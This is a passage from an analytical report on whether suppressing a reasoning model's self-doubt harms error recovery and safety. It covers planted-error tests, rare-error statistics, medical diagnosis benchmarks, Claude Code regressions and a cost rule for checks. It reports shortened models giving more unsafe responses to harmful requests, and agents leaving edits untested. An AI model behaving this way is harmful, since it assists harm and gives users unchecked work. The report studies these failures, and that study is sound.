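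Bypass is hard to distinguish from self-correction. A language model labelled the cases, and when Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions, the share of recoveries labelled silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89.2%. Two human annotators classed more cases as bypass than the model did in the main set of labels. They mostly agreed with the model about which cases were error propagation, but on BIG-Bench Hard they reclassified 40% of a small sample of supposed propagation as bypass, so the true propagation rates on those tasks are probably lower than the table shows.

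When testing the distilled model, Jia and Mu planted errors in the worked solution that follows the thinking, not in the chain of thought itself. This also limits the results, because a model may behave differently while it is still exploring.

### Steering a model away from reflection

*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) combined planted errors with an intervention that suppresses reflection. Two small non-reasoning models were given GSM8K problems, each followed by flawed working and a single cue. The cue was either a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait", a prompt to finish, such as "Answer", or a neutral token, such as an end-of-text marker.

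| Cue after the flawed working | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Gemma3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| End-of-text marker | 32.8% | 25.2% |
| "Answer" | 3.7% | 15.7% |

Chang and colleagues then built a steering vector from the average difference in activations between the reflective cues and the finishing cues. Subtracting this vector once, in one layer and at the position of the cue, generally lowered accuracy on the flawed problems and on a second dataset, in which models predict the output of short computer programs. Adding the vector raised accuracy, but by less, and they conclude that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce.

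This is direct evidence that steering can reduce recovery from planted errors, but it may overstate the danger of ordinary suppression. "Answer" discourages all further working, including checks. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing "Wait" with a neutral marker lowered the score by only about 3 points, while replacing that marker with "Answer" lowered it by another 29. A vector built from the contrast between "Wait" and "Answer" therefore probably contains a strong signal to stop, whereas SEAL's vector pushes a model towards carrying out its solution. Chang and colleagues also planted errors in working that the models hadn't written, and a reasoning model might respond differently to its own working.

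The effect also depends on the steering vector. Jia and Mu found that steering Gemma along a direction that predicted error propagation almost never changed the outcome. Steering with a combination of eight directions at the highest strength changed the outcome in about a quarter of the propagation cases, an estimate based on 57 examples.

### Rerunning problems that the model once corrected

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Silver and colleagues point out that an edit made by another model, such as changing 1.5 to 15, is often one the tested model would be unlikely to make. The tested model may find its own errors as convincing on rereading as it did when it wrote them. *FoE* (2026) found that self-reflection removed only a very small share of the errors that Qwen3-8B had made on its own.

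A second test therefore uses real corrections, cases in which the model made a mistake, visibly corrected it and got the right answer. Researchers run the same questions again with suppression and count how many answers are still right.

In April 2026, *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) reported a test of whether a model still recovers from its own errors under steering. The steering method is meant to improve accuracy rather than to save computation, by making the final answer draw on the reasoning in a more orderly way. The researchers picked 100 GSM8K problems that a distilled 8-billion-parameter model had solved through explicit checking or reconsideration. With steering, 97 answers stayed right and three became wrong.

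The result is mildly reassuring for that method, but it barely tests suppression. The model still wrote "wait" an average of 7.6 times per problem, down from 9.4. It used "check" about as often as before, and its responses were only 1% shorter.

Chen and colleagues also don't report a second run without steering. Sampling is partly random, so some of the 100 answers might have changed anyway. Steering might have caused all three failures if an unsteered rerun had kept all 100 answers, but it would have caused no net loss if the rerun had also kept only 97. A fresh run may also not contain the original mistake, in which case a right answer isn't evidence that the model corrected itself.

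Researchers can avoid that last problem by restarting the model just after the mistake. In the dosing trace, they would keep everything through "9 × 250 = 2,150 mg", delete the correction, and let the model continue with and without suppression. The rerun is then an error-injection test that uses an error the model made itself.

### The comparison that a suppressed model needs

No published study appears to have planted errors in a reasoning model's own traces and compared its recovery with and without a method for saving computation. Developers usually judge these methods by ordinary accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), for example, penalised words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but". This saved about 1,000 tokens per response with minimal loss of accuracy at every level of difficulty, but the result doesn't show whether the model became worse at recovering from its errors.

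Cheng and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the missing test. When they steered models towards confidence after a wrong proposal, the models made about a fifth fewer corrections. The researchers didn't break the result down by type of error or by where the error occurred in the trace.

A full comparison would work like this:

1. Collect traces in which the unsuppressed model reached the right answer, on problems like those it will face in use.
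2. Make several altered copies of each trace, with a calculation slip, a misread fact or a wrong approach, placed early, in the middle or late. Add traces cut just after a real mistake.
3. Continue every copy several times without suppression and several times with it.
4. Do the same with unaltered traces cut at the same points.
5. Compare the recovery rates for each type of error and position.

The unaltered traces show how much suppression lowers accuracy when there is no error to fix. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses a similar baseline, comparing performance with and without an unhelpful thought at the start of the reasoning. These invented results for the dosing model show why the baseline and the breakdown matter.

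| Planted error | Right answers without suppression | Right answers with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 97% |
| Wrong product, late in the trace | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong number of doses, early in the trace | 80% | 45% |

Suppression lowers accuracy by one point when there is no error and by slightly more after a multiplication error. After a wrong count of the doses, it lowers accuracy by 35 points, so the method probably keeps the model from rethinking the problem. Averaging over all errors would obscure this difference, and a test that planted only arithmetic errors would miss the large drop.

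The choice of error positions also matters, since both von Recum and colleagues and Jia and Mu found that early errors did more harm. However, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites work in which the chance of correction didn't rise or fall steadily with the depth of the error. Researchers should also record how long the model takes to notice an error, because if it tends to notice late, a rule that ends the reasoning early could cut it off before the correction. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a small model looking for the first wrong step in reasoning with one planted error often found the exact step but sometimes pointed to a later one.

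Using the same traces for both conditions keeps the comparison fair, but it may hide some of the harm. Traces from the unsuppressed model are full of "wait" and "let me check", and models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* found that inserting a single "wait" could make the word 100 times more likely later. A steered model might therefore show more self-doubt in the test than in normal use. Repeating the test on traces that the suppressed model wrote would show whether this happens. This is especially important for a model retrained with a length penalty, because the original model's traces may no longer resemble its own.

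The recovery rate also doesn't count how often a model needlessly changes a right answer, which suppression might prevent. For medical models, *Med-REFL* (2025) reports how often rethinking changes the answer and how often the changed answer is right. Reporting both would show whether a suppressed model has lost useful corrections or mostly harmful changes.

Even in a careful version of this test, a high recovery rate can't prove that a model will catch its own mistakes in use. A single planted error is simpler than a misunderstanding that runs through a whole trace. The test also uses only problems the model has already solved, which leaves out the hardest ones, where errors are most common. But a clear drop in recovery under suppression would be strong evidence that the model has lost some of its ability to correct errors.

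Whoever runs the model can afford the test. With 100 traces, three types of error, three positions, eight continuations and two conditions, it takes 14,400 continuations, plus the unaltered ones. Customers of commercial models usually can't run it themselves. Liao and colleagues found that closed models' interfaces generally didn't let them insert text into the chain of thought. The companies that sell those models would therefore have to run the test and publish the results.

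## How average accuracy can hide rare serious errors

Developers who don't measure a model's recovery rate usually rely on the fourth premise in the case for suppression, that a benchmark would show any harm it does. A benchmark can show a large loss of accuracy, such as QwQ-32B's on GPQA-Diamond under an early-stopping rule. It is much less likely to show a rise in rare but serious errors, partly because it has too few questions and partly because an accuracy score counts every error equally.

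### How many questions it takes to find a rare error

Suppose a model that answers questions about drug doses makes a serious error, such as recommending a dangerous overdose, in one of every 1,000 answers. Suppose also that the rate rises to three in 1,000 after the developer suppresses the model's self-doubt. If the model answers a million questions a day, serious errors rise from 1,000 a day to 3,000.

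The developer tests both versions on 500 questions, the number in MATH-500. On average, the model will make 0.5 serious errors without suppression and 1.5 with it. The actual number varies by chance, and the model with suppression has a 22% chance of making no serious errors.

Average accuracy is even less informative. If every extra serious error replaces a right answer, accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. The standard error of an accuracy score, which is the typical size of its random error, is

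√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions).

At 90% accuracy on 500 questions, this is about 1.3 points, so a fall of 0.2 points would disappear in the noise.

Even a test that finds no serious errors only puts an upper limit on their rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of one in 1,000 and 3,000 cases, that chance is about 5%. A developer who finds no serious errors in 3,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. In general, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

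Showing that one version is worse than the other takes more cases still. Suppose the developer tests each version on a separate sample and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the answer is about 7,800 cases per version. Many of the benchmarks in the research on suppression have between 30 and 500 questions. Running 500 questions 16 times would produce 8,000 answers, but it wouldn't reveal an error that occurs only with a kind of patient missing from the 500.

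Developers can make the task easier by testing risky cases more heavily. If all the serious errors occur in the tenth of questions that concern patients with kidney failure, the error rates on those questions are 1% and 3%. The same formula then gives about 765 cases per version. But developers have to know in advance which cases are risky, and they will miss errors outside the group they choose.

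### Losses and gains that cancel out

Suppression can also change which questions the model gets right without changing its accuracy. In this invented example, both versions answer the same 500 questions.

| | Right with suppression | Wrong with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Right without suppression | 438 | 12 |
| Wrong without suppression | 12 | 38 |

Both versions get 450 questions right, an accuracy of 90%, but 12 answers have changed from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. The gains might be easy questions on which the model used to change a right answer, while the losses might include overdoses that a check used to catch. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar balance of gains and losses when they steered models towards confidence.

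A paired comparison runs both versions on the same questions and counts the answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right, as well as the total scores. It can also detect a net loss that the totals alone would leave in doubt. Suppose suppression turns 20 right answers wrong and five wrong answers right on a set of 500 questions, so that accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If those scores came from two separate sets of 500 questions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the 25 answers that changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to five would occur about four times in 1,000.

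Testing the model with and without suppression on the same cases also helps detect changes in rare errors. If suppression adds two serious errors per 1,000 cases and prevents none, a developer needs about 4,000 shared cases for an 80% chance of detecting the change, roughly half the number needed with separate samples. The developer needs more cases if suppression also prevents some serious errors.

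Developers still have to read the flipped answers. If suppression makes 12 correct answers wrong and 12 wrong answers correct, McNemar's test shows no difference, because it only compares the number of flips in each direction. Developers also need to run the unsuppressed model a second time to see how many answers flip by chance. If 11 answers flip each way between those two runs, the 12 in each direction under suppression are probably noise. If only two flip each way, suppression has probably changed about 20 answers.

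A large loss of accuracy can also fail to reach statistical significance. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compared four models' diagnoses from the first 24 hours of patient data with their diagnoses from the complete record. The share of patients for whom DeepSeek V3.1's top diagnosis was right fell from 68.5% to 57.1%, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A developer who reported an 11-point drop like that as "no significant loss of accuracy" would be technically correct but very misleading.

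### Counting some errors as worse than others

Severity weights assign larger numbers to worse errors. In the invented example, all 12 gains fix trivial errors, but three of the 12 losses are dangerous errors.

| Type of error | Weight | Errors without suppression | Errors with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as poor rounding | 1 | 40 | 37 |
| Moderate, such as a dose too low to work well | 10 | 9 | 9 |
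| Dangerous, such as a large overdose | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total errors** | | **50** | **50** |
| **Weighted total** | | **230** | **527** |

Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the weighted total more than doubles. The weights are a value judgement, and someone else might reasonably count an overdose as 1,000 times as bad as a rounding error. The weighted total also depends heavily on three answers, so it is noisier than accuracy and needs a larger test. It's best to publish the number of errors of each type as well, so that readers can apply their own weights.

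A single accuracy figure can leave out a lot, as a medical result shows. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

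These are impressive results on a realistic kind of task. Lapid (2026) explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that the system has to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and updates its assessment as results arrive. But the cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not show what would happen to patients.

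In their preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one.

| Score | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a more specific version of it | Correct |
| 4 | The right disease, with a minor omission or imprecision | Correct |
| 3 | The right general category, with a major error that would change the tests or prognosis | Wrong |
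| 2 | Largely incorrect, and would misdirect the search for the cause | Wrong |
| 1 | Completely incorrect, and would probably lead to harmful care | Wrong |

The bottom three scores all count as errors in the accuracy figure. If the October result uses the same scale, MAI-DxO got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong. Accuracy would be 83% whether nearly all of those errors were 3s or nearly all were 1s. An appendix to the preprint charts the individual scores for the 56 most recent cases, but the main results don't break down the errors by score.

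Even a full breakdown wouldn't measure severity very well, because the scale mostly reflects how far a diagnosis is from the right one. A system might score 2 for confusing two untreatable diseases, which would do little harm, or for missing a treatable infection, which could kill the patient. Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their cases involved healthy people, so they couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

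The preprint also shows that average accuracy can be a poor measure of the value of questioning a diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, including a challenger who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly when working alone and 81.9% with the panel. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735.

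One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisoning from the first round, asked about hand sanitiser and got the diagnosis right. Nori and colleagues say that o3 alone seemed to anchor on first impressions, while the panel often looked for evidence against its current idea. They based this on reading selected cases. They also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the challenger contributed.

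A score for final diagnoses can also hide a weakness earlier in the process. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the possible diagnoses. A test that scores only final answers could therefore easily miss premature closure, which is settling on one diagnosis before adequately considering the alternatives.

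### Running each question several times

The same question can get a safe answer in one run and a dangerous one in the next. Worst-of-several scoring runs each question a fixed number of times and keeps the worst result. If the chance of a serious error on a question is *q* in each run, the chance of at least one in *k* runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions and, on average, make a serious error in 1% of their answers. The first model always fails on the same question and never on the others, while the second has a 1% chance of failing on each question. After ten runs, the first model has failed on one question and the second on about ten. Their average error rates are the same, but the developer can add a check for the one question the first model gets wrong. That won't work for the second model, because it could fail on any question.

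This kind of scoring can show whether a model has lost a check that used to catch occasional errors. Suppose that, on one question about kidney failure, a model recommends an overdose in 5% of runs without suppression and 25% with it. If the developer runs each version once, there is a 71% chance that neither answer will recommend an overdose. In ten runs of each version, the chance of at least one overdose recommendation is 40% without suppression and 94% with it.

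The worst result can only stay the same or get worse as the number of runs increases, so both versions need the same number of runs. Labelling mistakes also accumulate. If a language model judges the answers and wrongly calls 1% of safe ones dangerous, then after ten runs it will have flagged about 10% of the questions whose answers were all safe. A person should therefore check the answers it flags.

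### Safety losses after shortening a model's reasoning

Even a very large benchmark won't reveal a harm it doesn't measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether methods that shorten a chain of thought affect a model's safety, its resistance to making things up and its performance in different languages. It used six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and compared each shortened version with the original.

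They tested safety with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and 176 harmful agent tasks from AgentHarm. To test whether the model made things up, they gave it FaithEval questions that the accompanying text didn't answer and counted how often it recognised this. They tested performance across languages with MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions in 29 languages.

Zeng and colleagues tested more methods on Qwen3-8B than on any other model. L1 uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model thinks, and the table gives results for one of its two versions. "Be concise" is an instruction in the prompt, and TokenSkip removes tokens from the reasoning. The last method, their own, trains the model on pairs of answers in which the better one is also shorter.

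| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Accuracy across languages | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| L1 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% |
| Preference training | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% |

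L1 made the model more accurate across languages and better at recognising unanswerable questions, but also less safe. The model gave 40 more unsafe responses to the 400 harmful requests, a difference about three times its standard error. A developer who looked only at accuracy on exam questions would have seen an improvement. The average of the scores for harmful requests, languages and unanswerable questions fell by only 1.5 points, from 70.2% to 68.7%.

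The original model already responded unsafely to nearly a third of the harmful requests, so these errors weren't rare. HarmBench labels each response only as safe or unsafe, so the results don't show how dangerous the additional unsafe responses were. Each model also answered each request only once, always choosing its most probable next token, so the results don't show how much worse the worst of several sampled responses might be.

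The labels seem fairly reliable. A safety model called Llama Guard 3 produced them, and they matched human labels on 90% of a sample of 513 responses.

The type of harm varied from model to model. L1 barely changed the share of safe responses in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but cut its recognition of unanswerable questions from 51% to 34.6%. A different method that pruned the reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview raised accuracy across languages from 61.3% to 69% but cut the share of safe responses from 64.2% to 54.2%.

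Zeng and colleagues' own summary score conceals that last loss. To compare methods across models, they calculate

E = (new score ÷ original score)² × √(original length ÷ new length).

A value above 1 indicates a net benefit. On harmful requests, the pruned QwQ-32B-Preview used 847 tokens instead of 1,718, and

E = (54.2 ÷ 64.2)² × √(1,718 ÷ 847) = 1.02.

The change therefore scores as slightly beneficial, even though the model gave about 40 more unsafe responses. In the formula, saved tokens can offset lost safety, which may be reasonable for wrong answers to exam questions but is hard to defend for unsafe responses. Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing the unadjusted changes alongside the score, and here they are much more informative than the score.

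The cause of the safety losses is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training a model to be brief may overwrite some of its safety training, or that a shorter chain of thought gives the model less room to consider possible harm. The second explanation would be more relevant to suppressing self-doubt, because a model might recognise a harmful request only when it reconsiders its first response.

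Removing more text didn't always lead to a larger drop in safe responses. On harmful requests, TokenSkip shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning to 500 tokens and L1 shortened it to 553, but safe responses fell by only 3.5 points with TokenSkip, compared with ten with L1. The instruction to be concise lengthened the reasoning on those requests from 682 tokens to 880, and safe responses still fell by 5.8 points, though some of that fall could be due to chance. None of the methods targeted self-doubt specifically, so the results don't establish what role it plays.

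Preference training can shorten reasoning without a large loss of safety. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3% with almost no change in accuracy. The model's share of safe responses to harmful requests fell by 3.8 points, less than half the drop with L1. On another 8-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. The improvement may have come from the training data, in which the preferred answers were better as well as shorter.

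### Three changes to Claude Code

A company can also fail to notice that a product many people use every day has become worse. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes, two of which affected how much the model wrote or reasoned.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long for a response that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had made the tool slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

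In this case the tests detected a loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter. A slight average loss can include a large loss on a few difficult tasks, although Anthropic did not publish results by task type.

Anthropic made another change on April 16, after weeks of internal testing had found no loss. It told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. After more complaints, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the word limits on April 20.

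When a company runs many tests, one of them may show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models had the same drop, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the test. It also attributed the drop to the limits combined with other changes to the instructions, so the limits alone might have done less harm.

The remaining change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn, so the model lost the record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. Anthropic introduced it on March 26 and fixed it on April 10.

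The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation at first. Initially, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

Users noticed a problem but had trouble identifying its cause. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. It found that Claude had begun to make more mistakes and to read fewer files before editing. But the shift started in late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. Another user complained of sloppy work even at maximum effort, which the lower default couldn't explain.

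Neither Anthropic nor Nolan reports any serious harm from these changes. The changes also reduced reasoning or text in general, and nobody measured their effect on self-doubt. The case is therefore better evidence about the limits of a company's tests than about the dangers of suppressing self-doubt.

Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable. A gradual release could provide enough cases to detect a rare error. If a service answers a million questions a day, a trial on 1% of them produces 10,000 answers daily, more than the 7,800 needed to tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%. But somebody still has to recognise the errors, and while programmers often find out when their code fails, a plausible but dangerous drug dose may never lead to a complaint.

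## When checks can safely be reduced

The earlier formula for a second look subtracts the right answers it spoils from the wrong ones it corrects. A decision rule also has to include the loss from an error and the cost of the check. A check is worth its cost when

[p × d × r − (1 − p) × f] × L > c,

where

- p is the chance that the result is wrong before the check,
- d is the chance that the check detects the error, if there is one,
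- r is the chance that the model then repairs it,
- f is the chance that the check makes the model overturn a right result,
- L is the loss from an error, in money or any other unit, and
- c is the cost of the check in the same unit, including the user's wait.

The quantity in square brackets, multiplied by L, is the average loss that a check prevents.

The values depend on the kind of check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a quick local check, a full recomputation and a superficial plausibility check. In the dosing problem, multiplying 9 × 250 again takes a few tokens but can't detect a wrong number of doses. Listing the doses can, but it takes more tokens. A check that the model ignores has an r of zero, so it is never worth running. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the same logic to medicine, where a test makes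 sense only if its result could change the decision.

### Two worked cases

Suppose 2% of a model's results are wrong, d and r are both 0.5, f is 0.1%, and a check costs one cent. In 100,000 checks, the model fixes 500 errors and introduces 98, a net reduction of 402. The checks cost $1,000, or about $2.50 for each error removed. They are worth running if an error costs more than that, as a wrong invoice does, but a wrong answer in a quiz game probably costs less.

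Now suppose that only 0.05% of results are wrong and everything else stays the same. In a million checks, the model fixes 125 errors and introduces about 1,000. The check does net harm even if it takes no computation, and higher stakes increase the harm.

With these values of d, r and f, a check that used no computation would break even when p = f ÷ (d × r + f), or about 0.4%. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, for questions about company accounts. They told three open models to verify and revise their draft answers. On average, this recovered 8.1% of the required facts that a draft had missed or got wrong, but damaged 6.7% of those it had got right. At those rates, checking helps only if more than about 45% of the required facts are missing or wrong.

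When errors are rare, the result is very sensitive to f. If f were 0.01% instead of 0.1% in the second case, the check would do slightly more good than harm, and it would pay for itself if an error cost more than about $400. By the rule of three, even a test in which the check overturned none of 3,000 right answers wouldn't be precise enough to decide this case.

The rule also applies to each check separately. After the first check in the 2% case, about 1.6% of results are still wrong, mostly because the check missed the error or the model couldn't repair it. A second check that repeats the same method might detect only a tenth of these remaining errors. It would then introduce more errors than it fixed, even though the first check was worthwhile. This is the best argument for keeping the first check and removing repeats.

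### When one kind of error costs more

The rule assumes that an error the check introduces costs as much as one it fixes. If the costs differ, let L₁ be the loss from an error the check could fix and L₂ the loss from one it introduces. The check is worth running when

p × d × r × L₁ − (1 − p) × f × L₂ > c.

In the second worked case, the check introduces eight errors for every one it fixes. If it fixes overdoses that cost $1,000 each and introduces rounding errors that cost $1 each, the check is still worth about 12 cents, far more than the one cent it costs. In the first case, however, the check does harm if the errors it introduces cost more than about five times as much as those it fixes. A developer therefore needs to know how common and how serious both kinds of error are.

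Doctors have a similar rule for deciding when to order a test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the lowest probability of disease at which a test is worthwhile, building on work that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. In the notation used here, that threshold is

p = (f × L₂ + c) ÷ (f × L₂ + d × r × L₁).

Medicine also has an upper threshold, above which the patient is so likely to be ill that the doctor should treat without testing. Similarly, when an answer is very likely to be wrong, a model should start again or pass the question to a person without checking the answer first. Böttcher and Felder assume that different tests make independent errors, but they warn that real results may be correlated. That warning matters more for self-checks, because the same model usually produces both the answer and the check.

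### Detection and repair in software agents

Few measurements of d and r exist, but Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They gave ten models 89 tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer, and ran each task three times. For each run, language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point and scored the solution to find out whether it was correct before the agent checked it.

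The agents checked their solution in 99.5% of runs. On average, their first round of checks detected 61.4% of wrong solutions, and they then repaired 49.4% of those.

| Agent | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected (d) | Detected errors repaired (r) | d × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 37% |
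| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 17% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 30% |

Of the four agents in the table, the weakest detected the largest share of its errors but repaired the smallest share. Its mistakes may have been more obvious. A developer who measured only detection would have ranked these agents in almost the reverse order.

Checking was clearly worthwhile on these tasks. About 68% of first solutions were wrong, so at the average detection and repair rates, checking would fix about 21% of all solutions. Nearly 10% of correct solutions did not pass the check cleanly, but even if the agents had ruined every one of those, the damage would have reached only about 3% of all solutions. A check would then be worthwhile as long as the computation it used were worth less than about 17% of the loss from a failed task.

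In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first attempt looked finished, but the proof-checking program rejected one line and printed the reason. The agent corrected the line, ran the program again and stopped. The check took little computation and gave the agent new evidence, which a recheck inside a chain of thought can't do. These values of d and r may therefore be too high for ordinary self-doubt.

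These figures may also be too low for an agent's whole run, because Luo and colleagues labelled only the first round of checks. The agents' average accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the end, and first-round detection and repair explain only about three quarters of that rise. The labels also contain errors, since the three models that produced them were right 77–87% of the time on 20 runs that people had checked.

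The 99.5% figure can be consistent with the finding by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues that coding agents rarely ran a check after a round of editing, because Luo and colleagues counted any check after a complete solution, even a quick look at a file. An agent can check once at the end and still leave most of its edits untested.

Only 51.5% of the solutions that passed these checks were right, largely because so many were wrong to begin with. If only 2% of solutions had been wrong, about 99% of those that passed the same checks would have been right. A passed check therefore deserves much less trust on hard tasks than on easy ones.

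Developers can also improve checks instead of removing them. Luo and colleagues had three smaller models write solutions and a stronger model take over to verify and repair those solutions. They trained the smaller models on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. Accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. On tasks that every version could solve, the trained models wrote more text but took fewer turns, and their total token use fell by 0.3% to 22.4%.

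### Choosing which answers to check

If a developer can check only some answers, the best ones to check are those that checking is likely to fix. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B in *Think Again or Think Longer?*. The model first answered within a limit of 4,096 tokens. A small classifier then estimated how likely verification was to fix the answer, based on the question, the attempt and signs such as whether the attempt had hit the limit. If the estimate was high enough, the model ran at least two checks designed for that answer.

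| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Answers verified | Right answers made wrong (share of all questions) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, no verification | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| MATH-500, verify everything | 75.5% | 100% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| MATH-500, verify selectively | 76.3% | 48.2% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| GSM8K, no verification | 93.4% | 0% | 0% | 1,180 |
| GSM8K, verify everything | 93.4% | 100% | 1.25% | 2,932 |
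| GSM8K, verify selectively | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 1,335 |

On GSM8K, verifying 3% of the answers worked better than verifying all of them. On MATH-500, the selective method was about as accurate as verifying everything and turned fewer than half as many right answers into wrong ones. The classifier had learned only from mathematics problems similar to those in MATH-500, so its success on GSM8K is encouraging.

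The table below gives values for the decision rule, calculated from these results for the case where the model verified every answer. It includes CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Benchmark | Wrong before checking (p) | Wrong answers fixed (d × r) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Lowest p at which a free check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 41.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
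| GSM8K | 6.6% | 19% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 23.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 51% |

Verification lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 76.5% to 72.3% and had no net effect on accuracy on GSM8K, even though the model made more than three times as many errors on CommonsenseQA. A high error rate is not enough to justify a check if the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Most of the benefit of verification on MATH-500, however, came from questions the model hadn't finished answering. It hit its token limit on 45.4% of the questions, and verification raised its accuracy on those from 11.9% to 48.7%. Among answers it had finished, accuracy was already 98.2%, and verifying all of them lowered it slightly to 97.8%. Doubling the token limit for the first attempt gave 76% accuracy with 28% fewer tokens than selective verification. Dip and colleagues sensibly advise developers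 to set the initial limit properly before adding a second stage.

The experiment therefore supports letting a model finish more strongly than it supports keeping the model's self-doubt. It used one small model, and the checks came after a complete attempt rather than in the middle of the reasoning.

Guo and colleagues repaired a draft only if its predicted share of missing or wrong facts was above their break-even threshold. This raised the share of correct facts by 0.8 to 1.5 points compared with repairing every draft.

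They also told the model where to look and limited what it could change, which reduced the damage a check could do. In one example, a draft assigned two figures from a company's accounts to the wrong columns. When given a general instruction to verify, the model confirmed that both numbers were in the accounts and left the mistake in place. Checking which number belonged to which column would have found it. When the researchers let one model rewrite its answers freely, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 27.4%, a net loss of 11 correct answers out of 135. A narrower check can thus have a higher d and a lower f.

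### Conditions for a safe reduction

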